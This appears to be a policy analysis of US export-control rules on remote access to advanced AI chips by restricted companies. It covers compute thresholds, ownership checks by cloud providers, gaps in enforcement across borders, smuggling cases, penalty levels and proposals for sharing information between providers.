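A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100 this is

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

with 16-bit numbers. The peak doubles with 8-bit numbers, but the length halves, so the TPP stays the same. This avoids the uncertainty over number formats in SB 1047's cluster threshold.

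The limit is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 758 chips. Another article in National Law Review (2026) makes the same conversion for newer hardware.

| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

For a large AI company this is very little. Anthropic's original contract with SpaceX was for about 325,000 chips, more than 400 times as many as 758. At the $1.95 per chip-hour used earlier, 758 H100s would cost about $1.1 million a month. At 40% of their peak, they would take

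10^26 ÷ (758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

or about ten and a half years, to perform the 10^26 operations at which the American state laws begin. They would reach the EU's 10^25 in just over a year.

The rule also has no minimum rental period. A restricted company exceeds the limit if it rents 800 H100s for a weekend but not if it rents 700 for five years, even though the longer rental can perform hundreds of times as many operations.

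The rule therefore restricts access by certain companies, regardless of the size of the training run. A Swedish developer could train the largest model in the world on chips in Norway without a license under section 744.24, provided it wasn't working for a restricted company. A provider would need a license to give the foreign subsidiary of a Chinese bank access to a far smaller cluster, even if the subsidiary used the chips only to detect fraud. In most cases, the provider has to find out who owns a customer but not whether the customer is training anything.

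### Who has to find out about whom

Under a note to section 744.24, the seller of the chips should obtain information about the data center's customer checks and be able to show it to BIS. Those checks have to cover whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control any of the customers, directly or indirectly. According to the preamble, as quoted in National Law Review, this is to stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

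If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, that is a "red flag", the EAR's term for a warning sign that an exporter must investigate. Unless the seller resolves it before the sale, BIS will presume the seller knows the chips are going to a restricted use. This is much stricter than Commerce's 2024 proposal on training reports, which did not require a provider to investigate. A seller that ships without a license must also tell the recipient that switching to a restricted use later will require BIS's approval, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

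| Party | What it needs to find out | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | How the data center checks its customers and their owners | Presumed knowledge, and so an unlicensed export |
| Data center operator | Which customers are restricted or work for restricted companies, and how many chips they use across linked sites | An unlicensed transfer |
| Customer that trains models for others | Whatever its contract with the operator requires | Loss of service |
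| Developer at a restricted company | Nothing under section 744.24 | Loss of service |

The ownership check covers more than the license requirement. For example, a Chinese investor might own 30% of a Singapore startup and the founders the rest. The startup doesn't seem to be a restricted company, because it is headquartered in Singapore and has no Chinese parent. The data center still has to record the investor's stake, and may then have to ask whether the investor has special voting rights. Holland & Knight reads the note as broadening "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership.

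Operators will get most of this information through contracts. Katten recommends that operators forbid use and resale by restricted companies, and reserve the right to audit and suspend customers. Resellers make customer checks harder. But section 744.24 gives an operator good reason to stop supplying a reseller that refuses to identify its customers, and gives the operator's chip supplier good reason to insist that it stop.

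This division of duties is almost the reverse of SB 1047's, which put most duties on the developer. Under the November rule, the operator can need a license to supply a customer and can be liable for doing so without one, even if it had no part in importing the chips. The developer doesn't possess the hardware, so it may have no direct duties, although it could still break export law by, for example, lying about its owners.

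The rule doesn't require an operator to judge a model's dangers, so the argument that operators can't do this is weak here. The worry that they will turn away harmless customers is much stronger. An operator that faces serious liability for misreading a complicated ownership structure will probably refuse some startups with a Chinese shareholder, even when the rule would let it serve them.

### The gap in the United States

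The text of section 744.24 does not cover data centers in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips in an American data center have not been exported, and that a transfer takes place within a "foreign country". A Chinese-owned company that needs a licensed provider to rent 800 H100s in Johor could rent the same number in Virginia from a provider without a license under this section.

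One reasonable argument for treating data centers in the United States and abroad differently is that American investigators can serve a court order on a company in Virginia and seize its records, which they can't easily do in Johor. But they first need to know which customer to ask about. Without the identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024, the United States has a stricter rule for cloud companies abroad than for those at home.

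### How much do Chinese companies rent abroad?

The government says it wants to align the rules on remote access with those on physical shipments. BIS says that Chinese companies should not be able to use data centers in other countries to get around the limits on buying chips. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), this approach treats remote access as a form of diversion, with much the same risks as shipping the chips to China. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that officials were concerned about use by the Chinese military and intelligence services.

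There is good evidence that Chinese companies rent computing capacity abroad on a large scale. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* summarizes a Deutsche Welle report that Alibaba's cloud business has six data centers in Malaysia and that TikTok's parent uses capacity in Johor. Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its Kimi K3 model on GB300 servers in Thailand. Four GB300 racks are enough to exceed the new limit. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure more capacity overseas just before the rule appeared.

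The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that remote access would supply about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027. It also estimated that about three-quarters of the overseas capacity was in Southeast Asia. If so, data centers there would supply about 18% of China's total at the end of 2026. These are one organization's estimates, and few companies publish how many chips they rent out or to whom.

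Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The United States does not allow Nvidia to sell those chips in China. Even if DePue is right, the companies could have rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones in China, and section 744.24 is aimed mainly at rentals abroad.

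It is hard to tell from outside whether Chinese customers are using chips remotely or the chips have been sent to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centers in Malaysia, is an example. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal. US officials have suspected it of helping to divert chips to China, which it denies. The old rules may have allowed Chinese customers to use Megaspeed's chips remotely if the chips stayed in Malaysia, but they already required a license to send them to China.

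This evidence supports the claim that the limits on sales had a large gap, but it doesn't show how much of the rented capacity helped the Chinese military. The rule doesn't distinguish between military and commercial users, though case-by-case licensing could if BIS has the staff and information to do it well.

There is also an argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips, since the provider can cut off access at any stage. On this view, a Chinese company renting 2,000 H200s in Malaysia poses less of a risk than one buying the same chips for a building in Shanghai, a sale BIS has been willing to consider since January. A license for renting could include conditions on users and uses that would be much harder to enforce in China.

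### Does the law give BIS this power?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority to control exports, reexports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale questions whether that authority covers a service that a foreign company provides with machines it already owns. BIS had told companies since 2009 that it didn't cover such services, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought Congress needed to change the law. Fedasiuk says the Commerce Department's lawyers reached the same conclusion when the department considered regulating computing power in the mid-2000s.

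The strength of BIS's case depends on when the operator received the chips and when it took on the customer. The case is fairly strong for a new shipment. Exporters have long needed licenses for goods they know a buyer will put to certain uses, such as making weapons, and renting computing power to a restricted company could be another such use.

BIS has a weaker but reasonable argument that a change in how a data center's existing chips are used can count as a transfer. The definition of a transfer covers a change of use within a foreign country and doesn't require the item to move. An operator could reply that it uses the chips to rent out computing power, and that this use stays the same when a new customer logs in. That reply fits the 2009 opinion well. BIS would have to show that "use" includes the purposes of a customer who only has remote access to the chips.

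The case for requiring a license is weakest for an operator that already had a Chinese customer when the rule took effect. It must obtain a license within 90 days even though it has not shipped or changed anything. WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the license would lift.

A court may not settle any of this for a long time. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the statute ordinarily used to challenge agencies in court, so a challenger would need another basis, such as a claim that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. A company that depends on licenses may also prefer not to sue the agency that issues them. The Remote Access Security Act, if passed, would remove much of the doubt for the future.

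### A new reading of the 2023 rule

BIS also claims that some of this renting was illegal all along. According to the preamble, which Holland & Knight quote, the control on chips "for an entity" in China "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where that entity itself receives or uses the chips. BIS says the control also covers chips for a data center if a restricted company is its "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that the company has more than 50% of the total computing power. It advises companies that have broken this requirement to report themselves.

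This older control and section 744.24 cover different cases.

| H100s in the data center | Rented to one Chinese company | Older control, as BIS reads it? | Section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | Yes, 60% | No, 0.9 million TPP |
| 1,000 | 800 | Yes, 80% | Yes, 12.7 million |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | No, 20% | Yes, 31.7 million |
| 10,000 | 500 | No, 5% | No, 7.9 million |

The first row matters most for small operators because the older control has no minimum size. An operator far below the 12 million limit could still be breaking the law as BIS understands it.

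BIS can argue that "for" is broad and that a data center built mainly to serve one Chinese company is, in the ordinary sense, for that company. But the 2023 rule contains no 50% test, and BIS did not publicly withdraw its 2009 opinion when it issued the rule. National Law Review calls the new reading retroactive. A company accused of a violation in 2024 would have a strong argument that it had no fair warning. That argument would be much weaker if the company had arranged the purchase with a Chinese customer in advance, because the chips would then have been for that customer from the start.

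A company that reports itself for a past rental may get more lenient treatment, but it also tells the government about conduct that a court might have found lawful. Katten recommends getting legal advice first.

### Reactions in Washington, Beijing and Southeast Asia

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the administration was divided. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in President Biden's National Security Council, attributed the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned as head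 of Nvidia four days before the announcement, amid reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule. Nvidia had lobbied against it, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's trade with other countries. It also said the measures broke understandings between the two governments, and it promised to respond.

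Singapore first responded that it was studying the details. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. That may overstate the effect of section 744.24 alone, since an operator can keep its chips and look for other customers. The five-country requirement may be a bigger problem for local companies, which need a license to expand even if they have no Chinese customers, while their American competitors don't need one. The American companies' advantage may not last, because President Trump has also talked about restricting their data centers abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

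The governments of the five countries can't change the rule, but they can affect how BIS applies it. When BIS reviews a license for one of these countries, it will consider the country's own export controls and its cooperation with American enforcement. If a country tolerates evasion, BIS may consider import restrictions and further license requirements. Malaysia or Singapore could improve its companies' chances of getting a license by requiring data centers to identify their customers and sharing the results with the US government, but it would be helping to enforce US policy against one of its largest trading partners.

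## Why are these duties hard to enforce?

Nearly all the duties on compute providers start with identifying the customer, finding out who owns it and deciding whether a rule applies. But a developer that wants to avoid attention can keep its name out of the provider's records quite cheaply. Even accurate records may be in a country where the regulator can't get them.

### The name on the account

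A cloud provider can have accurate customer records and still not know who is training a model on its chips. Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants to train a model on 2,000 H100 chips. It pays a small Singapore company whose only registered shareholder is a Singapore resident. That company rents the chips from a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, which holds the account at a large cloud provider. The provider's own records identify only the reseller. If the provider requires the reseller to name its customer and that customer's owner, it learns about the Singapore company and its shareholder, but not about the developer in Shanghai.

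An ownership check relies on company registers, share certificates and the customer's own statements. It can show who legally held the shares on a given day, which company is at the top of a corporate group, and whether a known restricted company is a shareholder. It can't rule out a private agreement under which the shareholder acts for someone else, and it goes out of date as soon as the shares change hands. It also doesn't show who directs the training. The Shanghai developer owns nothing in this chain. The November rule still covers the rental because the computing power is for a restricted company, but the provider would have to learn that from another source.

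The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore chip buyer that US officials suspected of diverting chips to China, shows how long even professionals can take to trace a company's ownership. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied corporate and trade records and counted $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports between 2022 and 2025. It concluded only that the company's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Senator Cotton's office (2025) had called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese cloud company with state backing, while Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China. The US government's investigation began in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to the Commerce Department's account in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List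 only on November 23, 2026. A cloud provider's compliance staff, with a few days to approve an account, would probably not have done better.

One remedy is to automatically restrict the subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List, so that officials don't have to find and list each one. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* did this in September 2025 for any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. The rule would apply if one listed company held 30% and another held 20%, but not if the second held 19%, even though the two together might still control the company.

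BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after about six weeks and has extended the suspension through January 10, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links this to the trade truce with China, under which China suspended its own limits on rare earth exports. Exporters must still investigate when they know that a listed company owns part of a customer.

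For a large cluster, the provider would do better to ask who directs the work as well as who owns the customer. It could require the developer that controls the training run to sign a statement saying who can start and stop the run and who will receive the weights, and require a new statement whenever the developer changed. A reseller would have to get the same statement from its customer and pass it on, or lose its supply of computing power. The provider could then check the statement against where the money came from and where the administrators logged in. A customer can disguise a login address fairly easily, but paying tens of millions of dollars through several companies leaves records at several banks.

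However, cloud providers usually can't get those bank records. In September 2026 US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment describes a packing list showing 27 servers bound for Kuala Lumpur, followed by an email in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone on to China. Prosecutors also say that Lui's company received more than $176 million from two companies based in Malaysia. Anyone who checked only the shipping documents would have found nothing wrong. The signed statement wouldn't stop a determined liar either, but it would give investigators a specific lie to prosecute, and an honest reseller would have no excuse for not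 asking.

### Developers with their own clusters

Nobody checks a developer that trains on its own machines, so it can avoid scrutiny without using a false name. This leaves a large gap in enforcement. Google's AI laboratory alone was using the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, by the Epoch AI estimate given earlier, and much of that capacity was in Google's own buildings.

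Privately owned clusters are also a good place for smuggled chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, cites an expert who said that any such chips in China were probably in private clusters. A public cloud company that openly offered them would risk its other business with Nvidia. Rules for cloud providers would not apply to private clusters.

The simplest remedy is for owners to report their clusters directly, as the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024. A government would then know which clusters exist and who is responsible for them, at a modest cost to a handful of companies. But an owner could understate what it trained, and the government would need a record from someone else to check the report.

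| Independent source | What it can confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | How many chips the owner bought | Some developers design their own chips |
| Electricity supplier | Roughly how large the site is | Says little about what the machines are doing |
| Outside auditor | Whether internal job records support the report | The developer normally pays the auditor |
| Government inspector | Whether the machines and records match the report | Needs access, time and technical skill |

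Large clusters are hard to hide. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs around 140 megawatts. A regulator could therefore find most unreported clusters from sales and electricity records. Finding out what the owner used a cluster for is harder, because someone has to examine the owner's internal records.

Random inspections would make false reports riskier without requiring an inspector in every building. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither the American nor the European rules had developed a practical system of spot checks. If a regulator inspected each owner in a quarter of all reporting periods, chosen at random, an owner that lied in four periods would face an inspection in at least one of them with a probability of

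1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 68%

An inspection may miss a violation, but few large companies would be comfortable with the odds of being inspected. The main drawback is the loss of secrecy, because reports and inspections would reveal the locations of the country's most valuable computing sites to officials and anyone who hacked them.

### A fixed number and better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation, so a fixed compute threshold gradually misses models it was meant to cover. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If *m* is the number of months from now, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take

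10^26 × 2^(−m/8)

operations then. After two years that is 1.25 × 10^25, or between about 3.6 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 over the full range. At the rent used earlier, the cost would fall from $137 million to $17 million even if chips got no cheaper.

More recent work gives some reason to doubt that every developer benefits at this rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues reexamined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They tested important innovations in small models and added estimates for others, but together these explained less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which has a greater advantage in larger training runs. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the usual figure suggests, and developers can't make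 that switch again. The EU's 10^25 threshold and the American states' 10^26 threshold will still become outdated, but perhaps more slowly than the eight-month estimate implies.

Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is a more immediate problem. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its large R1 model, to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. When DeepSeek put a model of the same size through large-scale reinforcement learning instead, it solved 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take the smaller model

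6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20

operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. The expensive computation had gone into R1 and into the open model that DeepSeek started from. A customer who did the same on rented chips would have a tiny bill, and the provider would have no reason to look twice at it.

Lawmakers can respond by changing the computation threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to do this without a new law when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53. But it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. It has to fall to keep covering models with a given dangerous capability, but it has to rise to cover only the leading developers, because they keep using more computation. A threshold low enough to cover a distilled model would also cover many hospitals, banks and universities.

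| Trigger | When it is known | What it misses | Can a cloud provider apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Before or during training | Small models trained on a larger one's outputs | Yes, as an upper limit |
| Developer's revenue or spending | Before training | New companies and secretive state projects | Only from published accounts |
| Tested capability | Mostly after training | Abilities the tests don't cover | No |
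| Number of users | After release | Models used internally | No |

No single trigger suits both parties. A cloud provider can confidently apply only a compute threshold, so its duties should probably keep one, set at the size of rental worth recording. The developer's heavier duties could begin when its model reaches either a compute threshold or a tested level of capability. This would cover a strong distilled model once someone had tested it, which the Commission's power to designate models already allows. Testing would not help a cloud provider notice such a model during training, and probably nothing else would.

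### Orders that stop at the border

The government of the country where the machines are located can most easily demand the records. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed every public cloud region (a group of connected data centers near one city) of six large American and Chinese providers. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of them, in 30 countries, offered the Nvidia chips used for AI. The following table totals their figures by country. The A100 and the newer H100 were the best chips at the time.

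| Location | Regions with AI chips | With A100s | With H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| Mainland China | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| EU countries | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Everywhere else | 32 | 11 | 0 |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North" and those with older chips, better suited to running finished models, the "Compute South". Most countries had no public cloud region. Their governments could pass laws on cloud providers, but would have no provider in the country to apply them to.

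The census counts cloud regions regardless of how many chips they hold, so a region with a few dozen H100s counts as much as one with 50,000. It also leaves out private clusters and Google's own chips. None of the ten experts the researchers interviewed could or would say how many chips a region has, which cloud companies treat as highly confidential.

The five countries in the fourth row had no H100s in the 2023 census, but they have since become so important that the United States now requires special licenses for them. There appears to be no comparable census for 2026. One organization estimated in October that Southeast Asia has about three-quarters of the capacity Chinese companies rent abroad, which suggests that the 2023 map would now mislead a regulator.

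The United States can get records stored abroad more easily when the cloud provider is American. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American cloud company must give US investigators the customer records it controls if they have the right legal order, even if the records are in a Microsoft data center in Dublin. The Act doesn't cover a Malaysian company with no American business because, as Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* points out, a foreign server provider is not a "U.S. person". The United States can't easily subpoena that company, though it can threaten its supply of chips.

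Even a provider within a government's legal reach may face conflicting laws. Suppose an American prosecutor orders Microsoft to produce the records of a French customer in Dublin. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign order for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, though a company may have other lawful grounds for the transfer. The names and login addresses of the customer's engineers are personal data, but its total chip-hours are not. Microsoft could be penalized in the United States for withholding the engineers' details and in Europe for handing them over. China's ban on giving locally stored data to foreign authorities without approval could cover the chip-hours too.

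Governments can reduce the conflict by asking for less information. A report with the customer's company name, its chip-hours and the dates would rarely raise a privacy problem, and officials could seek the engineers' names later through the courts of the country concerned. Cloud contracts could also state that the provider will give this report to named regulators. This consent would help in Europe but wouldn't override Chinese law. The United Kingdom and Australia each have an agreement with the United States that lets investigators of serious crimes send orders directly to the other country's providers, but routine reports on training runs would need a new agreement.

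### What a violation costs

American penalties for breaking export rules have risen steeply. BIS counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Indictments and arrests rose from 112 to 162. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories.

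Cadence, which sells chip-design software, paid $95 million of the roughly $108 million in civil penalties that BIS imposed in its 2025 financial year, but its case did not concern AI chips or rented computing. The cases about AI chips are mostly criminal, and many are still awaiting trial.

| Case | Value involved | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Three men in Singapore, March 2025 | Not stated | Charged with fraud |
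| Cofounder of the server maker Supermicro, March 2026 | $2.5 billion, alleged | Pleaded not guilty |
| Nine people in Taiwan, September 2026 | Not stated | Indicted |
| Greg Lui, September 2026 | More than $300 million, alleged | Charged |
| Megaspeed, November 2026 | $4.6 billion of imports | On the Entity List; no penalty known |

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that Yih-Shyan Liaw used a sham company in Southeast Asia to send servers to China. Fortune (2026) notes that they have not accused Supermicro itself. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* connects the Taiwanese case to Nvidia's newer B300 chips. No penalty for renting computing power to a restricted company appears to have been made public yet, so BIS's claim that some past rentals were illegal is untested, and operators have no example to help them judge their own risk.

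BIS penalties are small compared with the value of the chips being smuggled. According to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, Epoch AI estimated in April that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The 27 servers in the Lui indictment cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $35,000 per chip if each server held the usual eight. At that price, the low end of Epoch AI's range is worth about $10 billion. BIS penalties for all products in those two years total about 3% of that. Investigators can also see very little of the trade in public records. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia over three years, worth $13.4 million in total.

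The maximum civil fine for an export violation is normally twice the value of the transaction. If fines were the only risk, a smuggler who makes a 30% profit on each sale would still make money on average as long as the chance of being fined stayed below 15%. For a rental, the maximum fine depends on how officials define the transaction. An operator that rented 800 H100s to a restricted company for a year would earn about $13.7 million at the usual price, so the maximum fine based on the rent would be about $27 million. If officials used the value of the chips instead, the maximum would be about $56 million.

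The risk of prison changes this calculation for individuals. Lui faces up to 50 years on the three charges together, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*, though sentences are usually far below the maximum. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions of people and companies in the 2025 financial year.

Losing its supply of chips is probably the strongest threat to an honest but careless cloud company. BIS can forbid a company to receive American exports, and a data center business without new chips soon loses its customers. But this threat works poorly against the biggest providers, because a government would hesitate to cut off a company whose machines run hospitals and banks. It is also far too harsh a penalty for filing a report late. The state laws on developers, by contrast, are too lenient, since their $1 million fine for a first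 violation equals about 14 minutes of what Anthropic pays SpaceX under the enlarged contract.

A sensible scale of penalties would start with a fine based on the size of the rental, raise it for each month the provider failed to correct the problem, and reserve the loss of chips for deliberate or repeated violations. Lower fines for companies that report their own violations would also help, because the regulator will find few on its own.

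### Too few investigators

BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, with about a dozen stationed abroad, according to The Atlantic's reporting in RedState. BIS has asked Congress for 290 more. Commerce reportedly assigned some agents to protect Secretary Howard Lutnick, typically three or four at a time. Commerce confirmed temporary assignments, citing serious threats against him, and said it had increased the number of agents, but gave no figures.

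These agents cover all controlled exports, from aircraft parts to software. In its 2025 financial year, BIS made 1,840 checks in 73 countries on how buyers were using American goods, and officers at embassies and consulates did about 88% of them. If a dozen people did that work, each averaged about 135 checks a year, or more than two a week, which leaves little time to go through a data center's customer accounts. An inspector who visits a data center can count servers and read serial numbers, but can't see who is using the servers remotely. To enforce the rule on rentals, BIS needs people who can read access logs, billing data and cluster records, and they can earn far more at a cloud company.

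Enforcement also depends on willingness to act. Former Commerce officials told CBS News that enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and that the department's leaders did nothing. Their account needs some caution because they spoke anonymously and no longer work there. But the Federal Register confirms part of it, since BIS added no one to the Entity List for more than a year after October 9, 2025. On November 20, 2026, Commerce's inspector general began a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that government training to help exporters avoid violations has slowed while penalties have risen.

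The EU's AI Office had just over 125 staff in 2025, who also handled research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. It has invited outside specialists to bid for about €9 million of work on testing models for serious risks, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangerous models. This is reasonable support for examining models, but it doesn't help much with cloud records, because the Act gives the office no power over the companies that hold them.

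A small fee on very large rentals could pay for specialist investigators. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, at $3.1 billion a month, comes to about $37 billion a year. A 0.1% fee on it would raise about $37 million a year, enough for nearly 150 investigators at $250,000 each. The companies would object, and a regulator that depended on such fees might be reluctant to stop a large training run. Congress could avoid most of that risk by sending the money to the Treasury and setting the regulator's budget separately.

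### Sharing what each provider knows

A customer that one provider turns away can apply to another the next day. US law partly addresses this problem for banks by protecting them from lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering. Cloud providers could have a similar system, in which a provider that closed an account over a false identity would alert the others. Using shell companies to get around a refusal would then be more expensive, because each company would be useful only once.

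A shared alert system would also give rivals a lot of power. An alert from Google or SpaceX could shut a competing developer out of most of the market, and even a harmless alert would reveal to competitors that the developer was looking for chips. The alerts should therefore be limited to facts about identity, such as a forged document or an account holder that doesn't exist, and exclude suspicions about what a customer is training. The customer should also be able to see the alert and have it corrected quickly.

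To detect training runs divided among several providers, a government office could combine the providers' reports. It could receive the customers' names and chip-hours without passing one company's figures to another. To match reports on the same customer, it could use the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that many companies already have because financial regulators use it. A law could require one for any large rental. The code would link two reports on the same company, but not reports on two shell companies secretly working for the same developer. To link those, the office would need the signed statement about who directs the run.

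The danger of such an office is that its database would show when each leading developer was training and roughly how much computation it was using. Foreign spies and stock traders would like to have this information. The office could hold less data by keeping only reports above a threshold and deleting them after a few years.

Neither system would stop a developer from moving to a country without such rules. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight of compute providers will succeed only if several countries adopt it, and that foreign governments won't join until their own concerns are met. Common standards would also lower costs for cloud companies, which could use the same identity check in Virginia and Johor. But countries may agree only on weak rules, or adopt good ones and not enforce them. An agreement without China would leave out more than a quarter of the regions with AI chips in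 the 2023 census, while one that included China might require the United States to share information it now tries to keep from China.

Countries might agree more easily on an international standard that requires every large customer to say truthfully who directs its work, and every provider to keep the answer, while each country decides for itself whom to refuse. Singapore relied on a similar duty to be truthful in a case about diverted chips. In 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone from the United States through Singapore to Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reported that the government did not know where the servers ended up. Singapore did not have to enforce American export law to bring the case, because lying to a supplier was already a crime there. Under such a standard, companies from restricted countries could still rent wherever the local government allowed it, which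 the United States might not accept.
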